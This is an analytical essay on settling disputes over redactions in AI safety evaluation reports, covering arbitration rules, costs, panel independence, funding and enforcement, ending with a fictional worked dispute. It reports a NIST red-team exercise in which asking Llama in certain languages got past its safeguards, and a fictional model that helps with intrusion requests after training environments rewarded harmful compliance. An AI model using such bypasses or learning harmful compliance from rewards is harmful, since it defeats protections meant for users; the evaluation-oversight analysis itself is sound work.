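But a developer that runs the environment also controls what the expert can examine. It might leave out an older system that still had the flaw, by mistake or to make the fix look complete. JAMS arbitrators can draw adverse inferences when a party disobeys the rules or an order, so an arbitrator who ordered access to the older system could treat a refusal as evidence against the developer.

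Winter-Barker also points out that it is unclear whether a developer's internal messages about an AI system count as "related materials", which only experts may see. An evaluator might want to use those messages to show that the developer's real reason for a redaction was embarrassment. If they counted, the evaluator's lawyers would have to rely on an expert's account of them.

### Fees and delays

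Under the JAMS rules, the parties share the fees unless they agree otherwise. They also pay equal shares of an appointed expert's costs, though the arbitrator can make one side pay more. The party that starts a two-party case pays a $2,000 filing fee, according to a JAMS form for international cases. Arbitrators set their own rates, according to JAMS's *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield, and Swiss-U.S. Privacy Shield Fee Schedule*. Another provider, NAM, lists a rate of $950 an hour for property disputes in its *Realtors and Homeowners Fees for Arbitrations/Mediations Pursuant to Broker Agreements* (2026).

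At that rate, an arbitrator who spent 20 hours on a redaction would cost $19,000. JAMS (2024) charges a case management fee of 13% of professional fees in mass arbitrations, which would add $2,470 if it applied here. With the filing fee and an expert working 20 hours at an assumed $500 an hour, the total would be $33,470, or about $16,700 for each side, excluding lawyers' fees. Larger cases can cost far more. The American Arbitration Association's *2024 ICDR Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) gives median arbitrators' fees from $3,570 to $139,080 for different groups of cases.

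A large developer could easily afford $16,700, but a small nonprofit might accept a doubtful redaction to save the money. JAMS can also suspend a case if one side doesn't pay, unless the other side covers the missing share. When a consumer brings a case against a company, JAMS charges the consumer only $250 and the company the rest. An evaluation contract could include a similar term, though the developer would then provide almost all of the arbitrator's pay.

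The rules allow 75 days after the first conference for gathering factual evidence, another 60 days before the hearing must start, and 30 days after the hearing closes for the award. That makes 165 days plus the hearing, and the arbitrator can extend each period for good cause. By comparison, in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI sent its last redactions two days before METR published.

Actual cases often take longer. Business claims of at least $1 million that closed in 2025 took a median of 18.7 months to reach an award, according to the American Arbitration Association. International cases at JAMS that reached an award took 20 months on average. Under expedited procedures, more than 60% of awards arrive within six months, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A redaction dispute should be much faster than most of these cases, because both sides already have the passage and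 the arbitrator doesn't have to calculate damages.

### What a redaction clause would need to say

JAMS lets parties replace most of its procedures with their own. They can also skip the hearing and have the arbitrator decide from written arguments. A clause for redactions could therefore change several of the defaults.

| Subject | Default under the JAMS AI rules | Possible term in an evaluation contract |
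|---|---|---|
| Question for the arbitrator | Whatever claim a party brings under the contract | Does the passage fall within an agreed ground for redaction, and would a smaller cut be enough? |
| Truth of the finding | Open to argument | The arbitrator assumes it is true |
| Time to a ruling | 165 days plus the hearing, from the first conference | Ten business days, on written arguments |
| Developer misses its deadline | The arbitrator may continue without it | The evaluator may publish the passage |
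| Arbitrator is late | JAMS may replace an arbitrator who can't continue | JAMS appoints a substitute, and the passage stays out until the ruling |
| Publication of the ruling | Forbidden | The arbitrator writes a public version without the secret |

The wording of the question matters most, because an arbitrator enforces the parties' agreement. If the contract lets the developer remove "confidential information", the arbitrator may have to uphold the redaction of a confidential but harmless figure. If it lets the developer redact whatever the developer considers confidential, the arbitrator might only be able to ask whether the developer was sincere. The arbitrator can consider how much readers need a passage only if the parties include that test in the contract. The contract should also require the developer to justify the redaction, because otherwise the parties might spend the ten days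 arguing about who has to prove what.

The parties could also adapt JAMS's "final offer" option, in which each side proposes an amount of money and the arbitrator has to choose one of the two. In a redaction dispute, each side would propose wording instead. Suppose the evaluator wants to report that a monitor missed 25 of 500 attacks, and the developer would prefer "some attacks". An arbitrator would probably find the developer's version too vague, so the developer might offer "between 3% and 8%" instead. This would encourage compromise and make the ruling quicker, but the arbitrator couldn't choose a better third version. Under JAMS's option, the arbitrator also doesn't give written reasons, so the parties would need to require them if they wanted rulings to guide later redactions.

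### Secrecy

Under the AI rules, the parties and their lawyers must keep all details of the arbitration and award confidential, except where a court case or the law requires disclosure. An evaluator that won could publish the passage but might not be able to tell readers that the developer had fought to remove it. If it lost, it might have to stay silent about the ruling, and the developer could argue that even calling the redaction unjustified revealed details of the case. An evaluator with a right to criticise redactions, as METR has at Anthropic, might therefore be able to say less after arbitration than before. To avoid this, the parties could write an exception into the contract or use JAMS's general arbitration rules, which impose this duty of confidentiality only on JAMS and the arbitrator.

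The broader objection is that private arbitration can hide evaluation findings that matter to customers, other developers and the public. These groups cannot take part in the case or object if the evaluator argues it badly. A published ruling would let them see how the arbitrator interpreted the grounds for redaction, even if the redacted passage stayed secret.

JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an essay prompted by the Hugging Face incident, discusses a similar objection to mediation. Critics say mediation "trades public accountability for private convenience" because sophisticated companies settle quietly and the rest of the industry learns nothing. The essay accepts that mediation can't replace forensic investigations, reports to regulators or the rights of people outside the talks. When the public needs an authoritative account, a court, a regulator or an independent investigation should provide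 it.

According to the essay, mediation can still achieve things that lawsuits usually can't. Neutral experts could help the companies agree on what happened without putting trade secrets on the public record, and the companies could make enforceable commitments about testing and warning each other. They could do this while still willing to cooperate, rather than after years of litigation. JAMS sells mediation and arbitration, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

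The reply is reasonable for two companies that want to prevent another incident, but it doesn't answer the objection when the dispute is about an evaluator's report. The independent investigation has already taken place by then, and the private talks would decide how much of it the public could read. In mediation, an evaluator might also agree to remove a paragraph to secure future access, whereas an arbitrator would rule only on the paragraph. JAMS's model clause requires mediation first, so an evaluation contract that uses the clause should let the evaluator tell readers about anything it agreed to remove.

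### The developer as a repeat party

A large developer may go to arbitration many times, over contracts with suppliers and customers as well as evaluators, while a small evaluator may go once. The developer's lawyers would learn how particular arbitrators tend to rule. Arbitrators might also hope for more work from the developer, and JAMS might want the developer to keep naming it in contracts. An evaluator would have reason to worry, although none of this proves that an arbitrator would favour the developer.

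JAMS's selection process gives both sides equal rights. If they can't agree on an arbitrator, JAMS sends them at least five names. Each side can strike two and rank the rest, and JAMS appoints the candidate with the best combined ranking. Suppose two of the five usually favour secrecy, two usually favour disclosure and one is neutral. If both sides know this, the developer strikes the two who favour disclosure, the evaluator strikes the two who favour secrecy, and the neutral candidate remains. An evaluator that doesn't know the candidates' records might strike the neutral one and leave only candidates who favour secrecy.

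Secret awards make this worse, because an evaluator can't look up how a candidate ruled in earlier cases. The parties and their representatives must disclose past relationships with the arbitrator, and either side can challenge an arbitrator over information it didn't have when the arbitrator was selected. At the American Arbitration Association's international division, 37 such challenges in 2024 led to the removal of only about six arbitrators.

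Some evaluators could become repeat parties too. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might learn as much about the arbitrators as either company. Smaller evaluators could learn about them too if JAMS published the rulings on redactions with the arbitrators' names. The parties could also agree on a list of arbitrators before the evaluation began and take the next name on it for each dispute, so that neither side could choose an arbitrator after reading the draft.

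## Who would sit on an AI arbiter, who would pay and what would bind the parties

An AI arbiter might have enough work for only two full-time people. They would be hard to find because most people who understand frontier AI have ties to a developer or an evaluator. A developer could ignore the arbiter's rulings unless a contract or a law made them binding. The four precedents handle appointments, funding and enforcement in very different ways.

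| | US classification panel (ISCAP) | Output checkers at OpenSAFELY | Observer of Meta's 2020 study | JAMS arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Senior officials from six offices, plus the CIA on its own secrets | Two trained checkers | The academics on the text, Meta on confidentiality; the observer only reports | An arbitrator |
| Who appoints them? | Each office appoints its own member | The Bennett Institute supplies the core team | Facebook said it invited him | The parties, or JAMS if they can't agree |
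| Who pays? | The government | The Bennett Institute employs the core team | Facebook's announcement did not specify | The parties, in equal shares unless they agree otherwise |
| What may they see? | The disputed documents in full | The results and the counts behind them, but not patients' records | Meetings, emails and drafts | What the parties submit; experts can also inspect the AI system |
| What makes a ruling stick? | A presidential order | Files can't leave the system without approval | Nothing; he could only publish his opinion | The contract and the courts |

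At ISCAP, at Meta and in arbitration, the owner of the secret has a say in who examines it. This is tolerable at ISCAP because the other members can outvote the agency concerned, and in arbitration because the opposing party has an equal say. The Meta arrangement had neither protection, though Wagner did not have to make a ruling. If developers helped choose an AI arbiter, evaluators would need an equal say or an outside body would have to make the final choice.

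### Filling the seats

A panel of three could include a trade-secret lawyer to judge whether the developer had kept the disputed information secret, a security engineer to judge whether an attacker could use it, and an AI researcher to judge whether competitors already knew it. The security seat may be the easiest to fill, since Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testing and conventional security certification as mature and widely used.

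The AI seat is much harder to fill. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Most other people with similar knowledge work for developers. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators and developers' staff overlap heavily. They cite the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which warned of a "monoculture" of people with the same professional friends and similar ideas about AI risk. Panel members drawn from this circle might agree too readily that outsiders don't need to know about a finding.

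University researchers are the obvious alternative, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training them as auditors. But some of them depend on AI companies in ways less visible than owning shares. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A professor might hesitate to rule against a company whose credits keep the laboratory running. An arbiter's disclosure form should therefore cover credits and access to models as well as money.

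The developer and the evaluator could each name one member of a mixed panel, with an outside body choosing the chair. Each side would know that someone on the panel understood its argument. But the two nominees would often take opposite sides, leaving the chair to decide alone, perhaps without knowing enough about AI to tell which of them was right.

Another option is to choose three neutral members and let a specialist with industry ties advise them without voting. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, in which people who had recently left an AI company could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question but could not lead. They acknowledge that a subcontractor might then do all the real work while the lead auditor led in name only, and think requiring the lead to sign the findings might help. Making panellists sign written reasons would likewise make it harder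 for them to repeat an adviser's opinion without understanding it. This arrangement seems better for most redaction disputes, because an adviser can explain a narrow technical point and both sides can challenge the explanation.

Someone would have to assign panellists to each dispute. Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for assigning evaluators that would also suit arbiters. Under those rules, a committee whose members serve fixed terms would make the assignments. A company could object that a panellist had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose a friendlier replacement.

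The panellists' nationalities are also an issue. According to Brundage and colleagues, all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain, although people in other countries use the same AI systems. Adding panellists from elsewhere would achieve little if they could vote but had no control over the evidence, such as the power to demand documents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute seems to have had a similarly limited role in a joint test of AI agents in 2025. It wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

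No official list of qualifications exists to guide the choice of arbiters. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be under the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Regulators were still deciding who counts as a competent evaluator, and it is harder to decide who should judge evaluators.

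### Conflict-of-interest rules

Auditing has rules against conflicts of interest, and researchers have proposed versions for AI. An arbiter could adopt most of them, but several would need changes.

| Subject | Rule for auditors or evaluators | Difficulty for an arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit; other staff disclose theirs | Shares in a rival company also create a conflict |
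| Family | Evaluators stand aside if an immediate relative directly owns shares in the company | The pool gets smaller |
| Income | Other fields often worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees | There may be too few developers to stay below either limit |
| Waiting periods | People wait before moving between auditor and company, in either direction | Their knowledge goes out of date |
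| Rotation | New people carry out successive reviews | Rulings may become less consistent |
| Other work | Auditors don't sell consulting to the companies they assess | Many security experts and lawyers earn their living this way |

The rule on shares would have to be broader for an arbiter. A panellist who owned shares in Anthropic could profit from releasing one of OpenAI's trade secrets, so panellists should not directly own shares in any frontier developer. Index funds are a smaller worry. Many of them contain AI companies, but a single ruling would barely affect their value. People who have left a private AI company are harder to accommodate because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

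A longer waiting period would make panel members more independent of their former employers but leave their knowledge more out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given performance would halve three times while a researcher waited two years after leaving a developer, and the researcher might no longer know which methods competitors had discovered. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a length. A short wait before joining the panel, combined with a ban on hearing cases about the former employer, might be enough.

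The waiting period after leaving the panel matters more, because a panellist would know several companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period for evaluators, modelled on rules in nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing, which could also cover jobs at a developer's competitors. For a panellist, this could rule out every job at a frontier developer. Few AI researchers would accept that for part-time work unless the arbiter paid them during the waiting period.

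Rotation would make it harder for panellists to grow close to a developer's lawyers. But new panellists would have to learn how each company's systems work, and they might decide similar cases differently. Written reasons would help, since new panellists could read how their predecessors had ruled. Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on past connections would be impractical for evaluators because too few people have the expertise. They place more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing them in proportion to their seriousness. The same approach would probably suit arbiters, as long as the parties see the disclosures before a case starts.

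None of these rules would identify a panellist who leans towards secrecy or openness. Kalkar and colleagues recommend giving evaluators proficiency tests, like those forensic laboratories take, and hiding the test cases among their ordinary work. An arbiter could test panellists with old redactions whose contents had since become public. If panellists kept predicting serious harm from passages that had turned out to be harmless, the arbiter would know that they were too cautious. It could also give the same passage to two panels and see whether they agreed, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors.

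### Another place for secrets to leak

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a ban on embedded evaluators working at two companies at once. That ban could not apply to an arbiter for the whole industry, because its job is to hear cases from several companies. A single careless panellist could therefore expose more than one developer's confidential information.

The arbiter could reduce this risk by assigning each panellist to only one developer, so that none of them would see a second company's secrets. But three panellists for each of six developers would mean 18 people, which is a lot to recruit from such a small field, and a panel that heard only OpenAI's cases might grow used to OpenAI's view of what is sensitive. It would be easier to let panellists serve on several panels but show them only the disputed passage and the material needed to understand it.

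Charnock and colleagues list controls for embedded evaluators that would also suit a panel. Panellists could read the material on the developer's premises, using computers the developer manages, and take no copies away. The developer could vet them, limit their access to relevant files, end each session after a set time and record what they opened.

The developer could also learn a good deal about the panel's thinking from these controls. If a panellist spent an afternoon reading old emails about an embarrassing test, the access log would show it, and the developer's lawyers could prepare a reply before the panel had asked a question. An outside security firm could hold the log and release it only after a suspected leak. The panel's notes raise the same difficulty. For evaluators' notes, Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party stores sensitive material under agreed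 conditions.

Shared documents could also leak if a court ordered their disclosure. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts require evaluators to notify the developer of a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to protect sensitive material. An arbiter could go further and return every document after the ruling, keeping only its reasons. But that would leave less evidence to check if someone later accused the panel of bias.

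Penalties for leaking would have to suit panellists who have other careers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that careless evaluators lose their official designation and face legal consequences. A successful lawyer might not mind losing a part-time seat on the panel, but a lawsuit over a valuable trade secret could bankrupt a professor. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators facing this kind of imbalance will refuse the riskiest work, and they favour carefully limited legal protection for work done in good faith. A similar protection for panellists should cover honest mistakes in rulings but not careless handling of documents.

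Strict secrecy could also deprive the panel of witnesses. An engineer might know that a supposed trade secret was common knowledge in the industry, but be afraid to say so. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, an arbitration clause should state that employees may answer the panel's questions and that the developer will not punish them for doing so.

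### How much work there would be

Suppose there are six developers, the number of companies whose executives signed the White House accord, according to NPR. Suppose also that evaluators publish four reports a year on each developer, in line with the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. If each report contains three redactions that the two sides can't settle, the arbiter receives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 disputes a year. If three panellists spend two days on each dispute, the total is 72 × 2 × 3 = 432 person-days, or about two full-time jobs at 220 working days a year.

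No arbiter of this kind exists, so nobody knows how realistic these numbers are. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Disputes a year | Person-days | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 72 | 432 | 2.0 |
| One panellist settles two-thirds of disputes in a day each; the full panel hears the rest | 72 | 192 | 0.9 |
| Each dispute takes five days instead of two | 72 | 1,080 | 4.9 |
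| Each report has ten disputed redactions instead of three | 240 | 1,440 | 6.5 |

A dispute over a password or a customer's name doesn't need three experts. Sending simpler disputes like these to one person would cut the work by more than half. In the worst case, developers would contest more passages, which they might do if it cost them nothing.

The arbiter would also need enough people for its busiest periods, which the annual total doesn't show. If all six quarterly reports arrived in the same week, it would have 18 disputes at once. A panel spending two days on each could decide five in ten working days, so meeting a ten-day deadline would take four panels, or 12 people. They would have little to do for most of the quarter, so a list of part-time panellists would work better than a small permanent panel. Asking evaluators to stagger their reports would reduce the number of panellists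 needed. ISCAP, which relies on busy officials, took on more appeals than it could decide and built up a backlog of more than 1,200.

One US provider lists a rate of $950 an hour for property disputes. At that rate, an eight-hour day would cost $7,600 and the original 432 days about $3.3 million, which is $45,600 for each dispute, or roughly $550,000 a year for each developer. The arbiter would also have to pay for administrators, insurance and secure rooms. For comparison, Meta initially put $130 million into a trust to run its Oversight Board for six years, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions about users' posts, therefore had about $22 million a year.

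### Who would pay

The simplest method is to charge a fee for each case. This needs no new institution, but an evaluator paying half would owe $22,800 for each disputed redaction. The developer could instead pay the whole fee, even if an outside committee chose the panel. Financial firms in Britain pay for expert reviews that the Financial Conduct Authority requires, whether the firm or the regulator appoints the expert.

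Fees are more dangerous if several arbiters compete for business. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. A developer could do the same by writing the most secretive arbiter into its next contract. A single arbiter for the whole industry would prevent this, as would a rule that the evaluator chooses among approved arbiters.

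A levy would make the arbiter's income independent of any particular case. Compulsory fees from public companies and broker-dealers fund the US audit board, the PCAOB, and a company that does not pay faces legal action. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US government's reviews of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a similar fund for independent evaluations. A separately governed administrator would manage the fund, a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

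The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose includes a protected reserve for repeat tests, incidents and panels that review contested findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto spending from it. They don't list arbitration among the reserve's uses, but the reserve would suit an arbiter, who must be able to rule against whoever pays. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid payments that depend on a favourable result or that reward evaluators for finding more failures. A panellist's fee should likewise be the same whether the disputed passage is kept or removed.

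A levy on six companies would still break the usual 10% and 15% limits on financial dependence. Even with equal shares, each company would provide 16.7% of the arbiter's income. It would take seven equal payers to bring each share below 15% and 11 to bring it below 10%. If larger companies paid more, the arbiter would depend even more on one or two of them. Brundage and colleagues recognise the same difficulty for auditors and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. The percentage matters much less if the levy is compulsory, because a developer that dislikes a ruling can't stop paying.

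Under a levy, contesting each additional redaction also costs nothing extra. To discourage weak claims, the arbiter could charge a developer for any redaction the panel found to have no reasonable basis, and put the money into the general fund so that panellists did not profit from it.

Congress or another legislature would have to create a compulsory levy. Until one does, developers could pay voluntarily, as clothing brands do under the International Accord, a workplace safety agreement that charges on a sliding scale. Brands can decline to join, and so could AI companies. Prepayment would be safer. Meta can't take back the money in the Oversight Board's trust, though the Board relies on Meta to add more. The trust also holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent before one ends. For the AI arbiter, six years at $3.3 million would cost just under $20 million, or about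 $3.3 million from each developer. That is a small sum for these companies, and paying it up front would protect the first panels from retaliation. The arbiter would be most vulnerable near the end of the six years, when it had to ask for more money.

Philanthropy could get an arbiter started without money from developers. But Brundage and colleagues note that philanthropists already help fund evaluators. If the same foundation supported both METR and the arbiter, a developer could reasonably object. A foundation could also stop funding the arbiter after one grant. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who doubts that evaluation can last without "a viable business model", and the same doubt applies to arbitration.

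Public money would keep the arbiter from depending on developers or foundations, but a legislature could cut the budget after an unpopular ruling. Public salaries might also be too low to attract AI specialists. The government and the industry could share the cost, as they do at the Health Effects Institute, a US research body on air pollution. It receives money from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, but its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

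Insurers are a less obvious source of funding. Brundage and colleagues think they could be good funders of auditors because they profit from measuring risk accurately. They would be less suited to funding an arbiter of publication, because they can learn about a flaw privately, and publishing it may lead the developer's customers to make claims that the insurer has to pay. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any payment model for auditors, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

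### What would make a developer obey

The arbiter's power would depend on the institution that backs it. The parties could bind themselves by contract now, but stronger alternatives would need agreement among rival companies or new laws.

| Source of authority | What could happen if a developer refused a ruling? | How could the developer escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The evaluator publishes under the contract or asks a court to enforce the ruling | Leave arbitration out of its next contract |
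| Industry forum | The forum publicises the refusal, expels the developer or asks evaluators not to work with it | Leave the forum and hire someone else |
| Licensing law | The state punishes the developer, if the law covers developers as well as evaluators | Challenge the law or the penalty in court |
| Government body | The body orders the developer to comply or publishes the passage itself | Appeal to a court, or lobby the body's political superiors |

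A contract could go further than the usual promise to obey an award. Where evaluators need the developer's consent to publish confidential information, as in the contract that Reuters saw, the parties could agree that a ruling for the evaluator counts as that consent. The evaluator already has its draft, so it could publish after a short delay without waiting for the developer to act, and a developer that objected would have to persuade a court to stop it. This would give the arbiter something like the power of an output checker, whose approval is enough to release a file.

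The arrangement would fail if the passage existed only on the developer's computers, as it might if the rules forbade taking copies away. The parties could solve this by leaving the complete draft in escrow, with instructions to release whatever the arbiter allowed. Developers would object to another copy of their secrets, but one encrypted file in a lawyer's safe is probably less risky than a panel's notes.

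Even a well-drafted arbitration clause covers only the contract it appears in, so a developer that lost an important case could honour the ruling and then refuse to include arbitration in its next contract. An industry forum could make this harder by requiring every member to accept the same clause. The existing AI Evaluator Forum would not be a convincing host, because its founding members do evaluation or related research and none is a frontier developer. A joint forum of developers and evaluators would look fairer, but the developers would probably provide most of its money.

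The forum would enforce its rulings mainly through bad publicity, perhaps with a boycott. A developer that defied a ruling would lose some of the best-known evaluators if METR, Apollo and Transluce all refused to work with it, but it could still hire a consultancy that was not a member. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, investors and insurers to apply some pressure until there are formal requirements. This pressure might work on a company that sells to banks or hospitals, which have to justify their choice of supplier, but less well on one that sells mainly to the public.

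Companies can also narrow their voluntary commitments when they turn them into contracts, as thezvi argues happened with Altman's promise of access for evaluators. A forum should therefore adopt the exact wording of an arbitration clause, not just the principle of arbitration.

A licensing law could bind developers whether or not they had agreed. Most current state measures would not, because they license or register evaluators rather than developers. Ohio's bill, for example, would let the state revoke the licence of a verification organisation that lost its independence, but a developer has no such licence to lose. To support an arbiter, a legislature could fine developers that defied a ruling, and could also protect evaluators from trade-secret lawsuits if they published only what the arbiter had allowed. This protection would need less enforcement than fines, since an evaluator could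 publish as soon as the arbiter ruled. A developer would probably argue that forced disclosure took its property, and the first case could take years in court.

An arbiter that relied on the state to enforce its rulings would be limited by when the law allowed the state to act. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A dispute over whether to publish a monitor's miss rate would almost never meet that threshold, so a developer could ignore most rulings from an arbiter that depended on such a law.

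### A government body and the unpublished NIST study

A government body might have the strongest powers, including the power to check a developer's claims for itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would spell out what the European Commission can demand when it evaluates a model, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. An arbiter under a contract would see only what the contract allowed. If a developer claimed that a passage described a unique method, the Commission could inspect the system, but the arbiter might have to draw an adverse inference from the developer's refusal to show it.

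Those powers would help the public only if the government wanted to publish. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave. The systems included Meta's Llama language model, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Company representatives were present.

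The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants could also make other systems reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks and reportedly showed that some of its categories were too vague to be useful.

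NIST completed a report but had not published it when The Decoder wrote about it the following year. Several people familiar with the matter had told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected the reason was hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In July 2025, the Trump administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

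The evidence for a political motive is fairly weak because it comes from unnamed people who disagree about the details. The study was also the government's own work, not a dispute between a company and an evaluator. But the account includes no claim that any of the companies caused the delay, and it shows how a finding can stay unpublished even when no developer objects to it. If NIST had been the arbiter, a developer that lost a case might have avoided publication without defying the ruling, by waiting for officials to decide that publication was inconvenient.

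Kalkar and colleagues, one of whom runs Humane Intelligence, suggest that an oversight body need not be part of the government and that it may be wise to protect it from political changes. One possible model is the PCAOB, a nonprofit that has legal powers and is overseen by a government agency. Fixed terms for panellists and funding that doesn't depend on an annual vote would help protect an arbiter from political changes.

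The law could also favour publication when a deadline is missed, as ISCAP's old rules did if the head of US intelligence didn't veto a decision in time. The government and the developer could have a short, fixed time to challenge an AI arbiter's decision. If neither objected in time, the evaluator could publish without asking permission. A minister who wanted to block the decision would have to do so in writing, under his or her own name, and with a public notice that the block existed.

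## One redaction dispute followed from request to ruling

The following dispute is fictional, including its dates and figures. An evaluator tests a safeguard meant to stop a developer's model from helping people break into computer systems. The model helps with 14 of the 40 test requests (35%). To find out why, the evaluator examines a random sample of 60 training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model learned by trial and reward. In nine of them (15%), the model could earn a reward by carrying out a harmful request.

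The developer asks the evaluator to cut four items from its draft:

- the wording of the 14 successful requests
- the failure rate
- the date the developer learned of the problem, which was 4 March, 57 days before the evaluator's tests on 30 April
- the number of training environments the evaluator sampled

The two sides can't agree, so the dispute goes to a panel of three. Under their contract, the panel has ten days to rule, and a ruling for the evaluator counts as the developer's consent to publish.

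### Grounds and burden of proof

For each item, the developer must choose a ground from a closed list in the contract: security, trade secrets, legal privilege or a third party's confidences. Developers already give similar reasons. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted parts of a pilot risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model because they would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. An arbiter would need to know which reason applied to which passage, since each requires different evidence. The fictional contract protects trade secrets but not all commercially sensitive information, so the developer can't redact a figure just because it might reduce sales.

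The developer first objected to the failure rate because it thought 40 requests were too few to prove anything. That isn't a listed ground for redaction, so the developer can only publish the objection next to the figure. To get the figure removed, it cites security instead.

The party that wants a cut has to show that its ground probably applies and that publication would cause harm. In this dispute that party is the developer, which knows who has seen the information and when it expects to fix the flaw. If the evaluator had the burden of proof, it would have to show that publication was harmless, which is almost impossible, so it would lose most cases. An evaluator that wanted to hide its own test questions would have to meet the same burden as the developer.

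The developer can't prove that an attack will happen either. The panel therefore asks who could use the passage, what they could do with it, and why they can't do it already.

The developer submits its grounds and evidence on day 1, and the evaluator replies by day 3. The panel's staff consult both sides to narrow the dispute, as ISCAP's staff do with appeals, according to eCFR. The developer drops its objection to four of the 14 requests because they closely resemble examples anyone can find online.

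By day 5, a checker looks for ways to work out a hidden item from the rest of the report, as OpenSAFELY's checkers do with tables, and suggests the smallest cut that would protect it. The panel then reads the full draft, including the disputed items, and rules by day 10.

### The wording of the requests

The developer has a strong security case for redacting the ten requests still in dispute, because its records show that the requests still work and that a fix should be ready in three weeks. The evaluator replies that publishing the exact wording would let other developers test their own safeguards and let outsiders judge whether the requests were a fair test.

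The panel delays an item if the expected harm from releasing it before the fix is greater than the value lost by waiting:

p × L > v × t

Here p is the extra chance that someone uses the published wording to cause harm before the fix, L is the loss if that happens, v is the value readers lose each week without the wording, and t is the number of weeks until the fix. L includes only losses from misuse, because if the panel also counted customers who left after reading about the failure, the worst findings would be the easiest to suppress.

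Suppose publication adds a 5% chance of a $2 million loss, for an expected harm of $100,000. If waiting deprives readers of information worth $20,000 a week, a three-week delay costs $60,000. The panel should therefore wait, though other assumptions can reverse the ruling.

| Assumption | Expected harm from release | Value lost by waiting | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5% of $2 million = $100,000 | 3 × $20,000 = $60,000 | Wait |
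| Attackers already know most of the wording | 2% of $2 million = $40,000 | 3 × $20,000 = $60,000 | Publish now |
| Other developers urgently need the wording | 5% of $2 million = $100,000 | 3 × $40,000 = $120,000 | Publish now |
| The fix takes nine weeks, and the chance of misuse rises to 8% | 8% of $2 million = $160,000 | 9 × $20,000 = $180,000 | Publish now |
| The wording could contribute to a rare catastrophe | 0.1% of $1 billion = $1 million | 3 × $20,000 = $60,000 | Wait |

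Nobody could measure these quantities precisely, but the panel can learn what to ask about by trying different values. If the other figures stay as they were originally, the ruling reverses when the extra chance of misuse falls below 3%. The evaluator's best argument is therefore that attackers can already find similar wording elsewhere.

The catastrophe in the last row shows how a developer could abuse the test by naming a disaster large enough to outweigh almost any benefit to readers. The panel should accept a figure like $1 billion only if the developer can explain, step by step, how the wording could lead to such a loss.

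With the nine-week fix, releasing the wording partway through can cost more than either publishing immediately or waiting. The chance of misuse rises only from 5% to 8% when the fix takes nine weeks instead of three, because attackers are most likely to act soon after publication. Suppose the panel expects a three-week fix and releases the wording after three weeks, but the developer needs another six. By then, readers have lost information worth $60,000. If the chance of misuse over the remaining six weeks is 7%, the expected harm is $140,000, which brings the total cost to $200,000. Publishing immediately would have cost $160,000, and waiting for the fix would have cost $180,000.

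A fixed end date can therefore produce the worst result if the developer misses it. The panel still needs one, because a developer that could keep the wording secret until it finished the fix would have less reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to end the delay when the fix is ready or after 30 days, whichever comes first, but let the developer request one extension. The developer would have to prove its case again and explain why the fix was late.

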